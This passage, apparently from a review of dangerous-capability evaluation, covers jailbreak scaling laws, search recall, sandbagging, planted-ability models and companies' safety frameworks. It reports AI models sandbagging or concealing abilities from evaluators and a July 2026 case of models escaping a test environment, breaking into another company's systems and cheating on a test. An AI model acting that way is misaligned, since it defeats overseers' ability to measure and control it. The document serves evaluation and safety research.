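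*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenged the fixed power law. Biroli ran 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts against two models and measured the exponent at different numbers of attempts. For the smaller model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of prompts that have not yet succeeded by about 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. Extending a power law from a small test will therefore overestimate the model's resistance to a large one.

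Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in the test. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest prompt, the remaining curve is that prompt's (1 − θ)ᴺ. A longer list of prompts would delay the change.

Biroli's alternative has five parameters and allows the exponent to drift. It was fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each prompt, then used to predict the share of prompts that had still not produced a harmful answer after up to 10,000 versions. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta method's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. The absolute rates are much less certain, because when people checked a sample of the answers that the main automated judge had marked as harmful, they agreed with only 14% of the judgments. People agreed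 with 79% of a stricter judge's harmful labels, and the five-parameter method still predicted better than the Beta method when that judge was used. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion weights.

### More of the same inputs

These methods estimate what would happen if an evaluator drew more samples from the same source, but an optimised search changes the source. In the invented example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 50% only at about one prompt in 2.4 billion. An attacker who rewords a prompt in response to the model's scores doesn't have to draw 2.4 billion random ones. In the prompt-injection tests by Nasr and colleagues, successful searches typically took about 10 to 110 queries.

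Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Biroli excludes attacks that learn from earlier attempts. A forecast can also become much less accurate when the prompts come from a different source, even without any search. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to their mildest kind of password request and tested it on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

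Fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves, and the original scores don't show by how much. A forecast for a password-locked model could be accurate for users who don't know the password, yet fine-tuning on a single demonstration can unlock the model.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimised search has the opposite weakness, since it can find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use. A forecast from representative prompts addresses accidental harm to customers more directly than an attack success rate does. However, a low forecast doesn't limit what an attacker who can adapt or retrain the model could achieve.

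## How should safety arguments correct for incomplete search?

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such arguments often assume that if a model doesn't show a capability in evaluations, it probably can't cause harm with it. This assumption doesn't account for the search's recall, which is the probability that the search would have found the capability if the model had it. A clean result is strong evidence if recall is 90%, but very weak evidence if recall is 5%, because the search would probably have found nothing even if the model had the capability.

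### Adding recall to the argument

Let π be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and r the recall of the search. The search can find nothing because it missed an ability that is there, which has probability π(1 − r), or because there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − π. (This assumes that the search gives no false alarms.) Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two:

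P(present | nothing found) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)].

If the prior probability that a model has a property is 20%, and a search with a recall of 0.9 doesn't find it, the probability falls to 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. With a recall of 0.5, it falls only to 0.10/0.90, or 11%.

| Recall | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

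A 2.4% chance that a model has an ability may be acceptable if the ability is writing spam, but not if it is helping to release a pathogen. The prior is also open to dispute. Evaluators can base it on similar models, but most of what they know about those models comes from other incomplete searches.

False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the search wrongly flags a share f of the models that lack the ability, the term (1 − π) in the formula becomes (1 − π)(1 − f). With a 20% prior, 90% recall and f = 0.5, a clean result leaves a 4.8% chance that the ability is present, about twice the chance without false alarms. High false-alarm rates do occur. In the first phase of the UK auditing game, the blue team wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

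A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches with 50% recall will both miss an ability a quarter of the time, which lowers the 11% to 5.9%. If they always miss the same abilities, the figure stays at 11%. Different prompt attacks tended to succeed on the same unlearned models, so five such attacks provide much less evidence than five independent searches.

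Recall also depends on how dangerous the model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Let Y be the model's true level, ŷ the highest level detected, and s(u) the sensitivity of the tests to danger of level u. Then

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ s(u) du), integrated from y to Y.

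If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they notice a model has crossed a threshold T is

1 − exp(−s(Y − T)).

On a ten-point scale with s = 0.5 per point, the tests catch 95% of models six points past the threshold, but only 39% of those one point past it. If a model past the threshold would be only one point past it, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is past the threshold from 20% to 13%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it will usually be hard to measure the sensitivity of real tests accurately.

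### Where the recall figure comes from

Evaluators can estimate a method's recall by testing it on models with planted abilities, but they need many such models. Suppose a method recovers the hidden ability from all 20 planted models. A method with a true recall of 86% would do that about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 86%. To show a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, the method would have to succeed on about 300 planted models without a miss.

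The model under test may also differ from the planted ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Joshua Clymer, gives three reasons why results on planted models may not carry over:

- Developers deliberately designed the planted models to underperform. Natural underperformance may work differently and respond differently to training.
- A model might be able to resist elicitation and hide that skill too. Researchers would then have to elicit the skill before they could test their methods against it.
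- Researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance that they have already observed. If no known method brings out an ability, they can't build a planted model around it.

Even among planted models, recall varies with the lock and the task, as *The Elicitation Game* showed.

An evaluator can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose that a hidden ability, if there is one, has an 80% chance of resembling those in the planted models and a 20% chance of being a kind that the method never finds. Even if the method has perfect recall on the planted models, its overall recall is 80%, and a search that finds nothing lowers a 20% prior probability of a hidden ability to 4.8%. Improving the method on the same planted models can't lower that figure.

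Clymer thinks a good theory could partly make up for unrealistic test models. If evaluators have reason to expect fine-tuning to remove underperformance whatever its cause, and it does so in several very different models with planted underperformance, they have less need for test models that closely reproduce natural concealment. So far, the evidence for this is stronger for fine-tuning than for prompting or steering, which worked on some locked models and failed on others.

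### Limits on people and limits on the model

Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what human adversaries could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on how dangerously the model might behave if something in real use triggers behaviour that ordinary tests did not. In both cases the evaluator replaces an untrusted person or model with a substitute that should be at least as dangerous.

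A red team can stand in for human adversaries, but it must have more labour and skill than the people it represents. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. The contractors are not more capable than everyone who works on open models, but they can use the methods those people publish.

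Setting an upper limit on what the model itself might do requires more assumptions. One approach is to prompt a *helpful-only* version, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The evaluator has to list the reasons this version might still underperform. Clymer mentions sandbagging, a remaining aversion to harm, and a habit of imitating people when another approach would work better.

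Helpful-only training should remove any cause of underperformance that also appears during the training. It will probably remove an aversion to harm if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. It might not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few strategically important tests, so the developer needs other evidence that such sandbagging is unlikely. The pattern of scores may provide some, because a model that sandbags on a few tasks will have suspicious gaps in its results. If the model sandbags on many tasks, training is more likely to remove the habit. The pattern of scores helps little with an unusual skill, such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows what score to expect.

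Clymer also argued that models could barely reason about deceiving their evaluators, but that argument is weaker now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. These models were trying to raise their score, whereas a sandbagging model lowers its score, but cheating and sandbagging both require a model to act on the fact that it is being tested.

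The other approach is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks, which works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training corrects this. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on a random five and tests it on the rest. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it.

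Training can also fail if people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. Agents working on RE-Bench's research engineering tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such agents to imitate people might make them worse. During reinforcement learning, a model might also avoid trying its best strategies, so training never rewards them. Clymer thinks supervisors could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try.

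### Searching harder than an attacker

The most direct correction is for evaluators to search harder than the people they are worried about. Searching equally hard is not enough. Suppose the evaluators have a 50% chance of finding a certain ability, and so does an attacker, independently. The chance that the attacker finds it and the evaluators don't is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

With ten independent attackers, it is

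0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 50%.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In 2024 they thought this was possible in principle but well beyond what existing evaluations could do. They thought evaluators could probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret. The AI Security Institute adds that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and how much computation they can afford. A test could therefore match an attacker's token budget and still underestimate what the attacker can do. Larger budgets are also expensive, and scores on the institute's cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

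Evaluators who have less time than attackers can compensate with better access, for instance by fine-tuning the model or testing the helpful-only version. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this advantage disappears if the weights leak or someone steals them, so the safety case depends on the company's computer security. Tests with this access can also overstate the danger from people who can only send prompts, since some models that had undergone unlearning resisted prompt attacks but not tampering. A company that relied on the tampering results might withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

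### Margins and curves

A safety margin means acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Bova and colleagues' formula can be used to work out how wide it should be. To have a 95% chance of an alarm when the model reaches the threshold T, evaluators must set the alarm at T − m, where

1 − exp(−sm) = 0.95, so m ≈ 3/s.

With s = 0.5, the margin is six points on the ten-point scale. An alarm set that low will also go off for many models that are not dangerous. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests would halve the margin.

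In practice nobody knows s. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 review, still on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it used observations and rough predictions.

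A margin is also useful only if warning signs appear before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be so small that a model crosses it between two evaluations. Or one improvement, such as a new elicitation method, may bring out both at once, leaving no time to react.

A company can also publish a curve showing how the score rises with tokens, attempts or training examples. Readers can then find the score at the budget they expect an attacker to have. This takes many more test runs, and the curve still covers only one search method. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's original buffer-overflow tests and 0.71 with the tools that Glazunov and Brand gave it. Extending a curve from the original tests would not have predicted that increase.

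### Testing again, and testing by outsiders

Elicitation methods keep improving after a model's release, so Clymer recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals. Testers treat the conditions of use as fixed within each round and account for any new methods in the next. Retesting works only while the developer can still act on the results. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the company has released the weights, a later test may reveal a danger that the company can no longer remove.

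Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. The longer interval should improve each test, but it gives an undetected problem more time to cause harm.

Independent testers have less to gain from a clean result than the developer does. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outside testers evaluate the model first, then the developer runs its own evaluations, and the outside testers review those and follow up on any problems. Barnett and Thiergart also want outside testers to have the same access as the developer, including fine-tuning and the best scaffolds. Giving more people that access creates security risks. Outside testers may also use the same methods as the developer and miss the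 same abilities, so their clean result would add little evidence.

### Assuming that the ability is there

A developer can avoid relying on recall by assuming the ability is present and showing that the system is still safe. Suppose a search with 50% recall leaves an 11% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and safeguards would prevent serious harm nine times out of ten if it did. The remaining risk of serious harm is 1.1%. Without safeguards, a search with 90% recall would leave a 2.4% risk.

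Showing that the safeguards work usually requires another search. Adaptive attacks have beaten many defences that stopped nearly every attack in static tests, so the nine-in-ten figure needs separate evidence. Fixed limits on what a system can access depend less on testing, and they can contain some of the damage from a backdoor that no feasible test would detect. But they also block legitimate uses that need that access.

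OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a recent example of a company not treating uncertainty about a capability as evidence that the model lacks it. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Such caution can hurt people who would use the model for defence. CSIS notes that the abilities that help models break into software also help them find and repair its flaws, and argues against restricting them too heavily.

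### What the European Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, sets official standards for elicitation. The European Commission accepts the Code as one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

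The safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, contains the main requirements for the companies that sign.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model; match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model |
| Safety margin | Allow for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the failure of safeguards |
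| Access | Give testers adequate access, including to activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate |
| Resources | Provide enough staff, computation and time; at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations |
| Outside testing | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |

The suggested elicitation methods include changing the amount of computation, adding tools and fine-tuning. Some companies already report using such methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions cyber tests with flexible token limits, and results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

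The Code gives no number for the safety margin, and it requires evaluators only to *match* likely misusers, a lower standard than Barnett and Thiergart's. Even matching them could take much more than the suggested minimum of 20 days. In its rules on protecting weights, the Code describes non-state attackers as about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. In three months they would put in about 600 person-days, while five evaluators would put in 100 over 20 days. The comparison is rough because the Code's description concerns theft, not elicitation, but it shows that a 20-day test could fall far short of a serious attacker's effort.

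A company can skip outside evaluation if it considers the new model at least as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks are a form of passive search, which is especially likely to miss abilities that need better elicitation. The company must also not know of any difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and it must allow for uncertainty. But without a thorough search, it may miss such a difference. It can also skip the evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it must then treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty.

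### The companies' 2026 frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that seven of twelve companies with safety policies address capability elicitation. The newest policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle incomplete search in different ways.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states most directly that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse. OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins" and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. But the framework doesn't specify how large the margins are or how strong the evidence must be to rule out a crossing. It also allows some evaluations to help rule out a dangerous capability, but doing so requires an argument about the search's recall as well as a low score.

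Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. The company tests models with tools and extra computation, and can test more often or change the thresholds if rapid progress makes the gap between the alert and critical levels too small. It also acknowledges that its tests need to be conservative because others may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities.

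Google DeepMind makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than it does, so it may also use its own research progress as evidence. This is a reasonable way to measure what people can achieve with a model, but it could miss an ability that the model hides from its developers.

In the framework, Google DeepMind repeats the faulty inference when deciding which models are acceptable. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed capability levels, the company considers it acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Whether that follows depends on the recall of the assessment and the size of the buffer. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several changes but criticises the company for still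 relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on the overall argument. An earlier version allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but doesn't promise to meet every recommendation on its own. It does promise to publish risk reports every three to six months and to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous.

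Anthropic pays outsiders to report weaknesses through bug bounty programmes, and it wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants combined. This goal gives a measurable test of whether evaluators are better than attackers. Meeting it would not prove that the red team could beat a government or a secretive criminal group, but it would be stronger evidence of the team's ability than its size is.

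The policy requires an outside review if a model meets the capability threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they publish their comments unless the review is private.

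In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the company's threshold for automated AI research. But it also wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold. An independent evaluator might have judged Anthropic's evidence more harshly.

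### Worst cases and expected harm

Searching for a model's worst possible behaviour can make it look more dangerous than it is likely to be in practice. CSIS argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to causing a particular harm. A model's advice may be all that a well-equipped laboratory is missing, but an amateur may also lack materials, equipment and practical skill that the model can't supply.

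CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. If 20% succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with the model. But better plans did not clearly lead to better results in the laboratory. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed work with several stages.

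The laboratory trial could have missed an effect. If the researchers split participants evenly, and 5% would complete the work without AI and 10% with it, a trial of this size would detect the difference no more than about a fifth of the time. The result is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. It is also weak evidence about newer models or people who already have laboratory skills.

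Expected harm depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would find a way to do so, and how many of those could complete the remaining steps. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 1% of them can find a working jailbreak, and 5% of those who find one can complete the remaining steps. On average, 0.5 people succeed. If an expert then publishes a jailbreak that all 1,000 can use, the average rises to 50. A realistic estimate made before publication would be 100 times too low.

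The right search depends on the threat.

| Threat | Suitable search | Main remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in ordinary use | Large representative samples, with a bound or forecast for rare failures | Real use may differ from the sample |
| Determined misuse through a company's service | Adaptive attacks by testers with more skill and resources than the expected attackers | One attacker may still find something new |
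| Misuse of released weights | Fine-tuning and other tampering, with a margin for future methods | Methods improve, and nobody can recall the weights |
| A model that conceals its abilities | Fine-tuning on several kinds of task, comparisons between contexts, and safeguards that assume the ability is present | Nobody knows the recall for natural concealment |

An attack that alters a model's weights is a realistic test for a company about to release those weights, but a customer-service company worried about accidental rudeness learns little from it. A company that controls access to its model has a harder choice, because the weights may leak. It could report results with and without this attack and state the chance of a leak assumed in its safety case.

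Barnett and Thiergart are most doubtful about the last row, because a misaligned model might use abilities that no person can elicit. Fine-tuning requires examples of the ability, which nobody has if it is beyond human skill. Tempting a model to misbehave can reveal that it is misaligned, but good behaviour can't prove that it is aligned, because the model may recognise the test.

Barnett and Thiergart also warn that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. A targeted search finds almost none of the others, so a clean result barely changes the estimate of how likely they are. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main basis for policy decisions. They recommend stopping development at much lower measured capability than would be necessary if the tests were reliable, but concede that they have no adequate answer to how developers can ensure that AI systems are safe.
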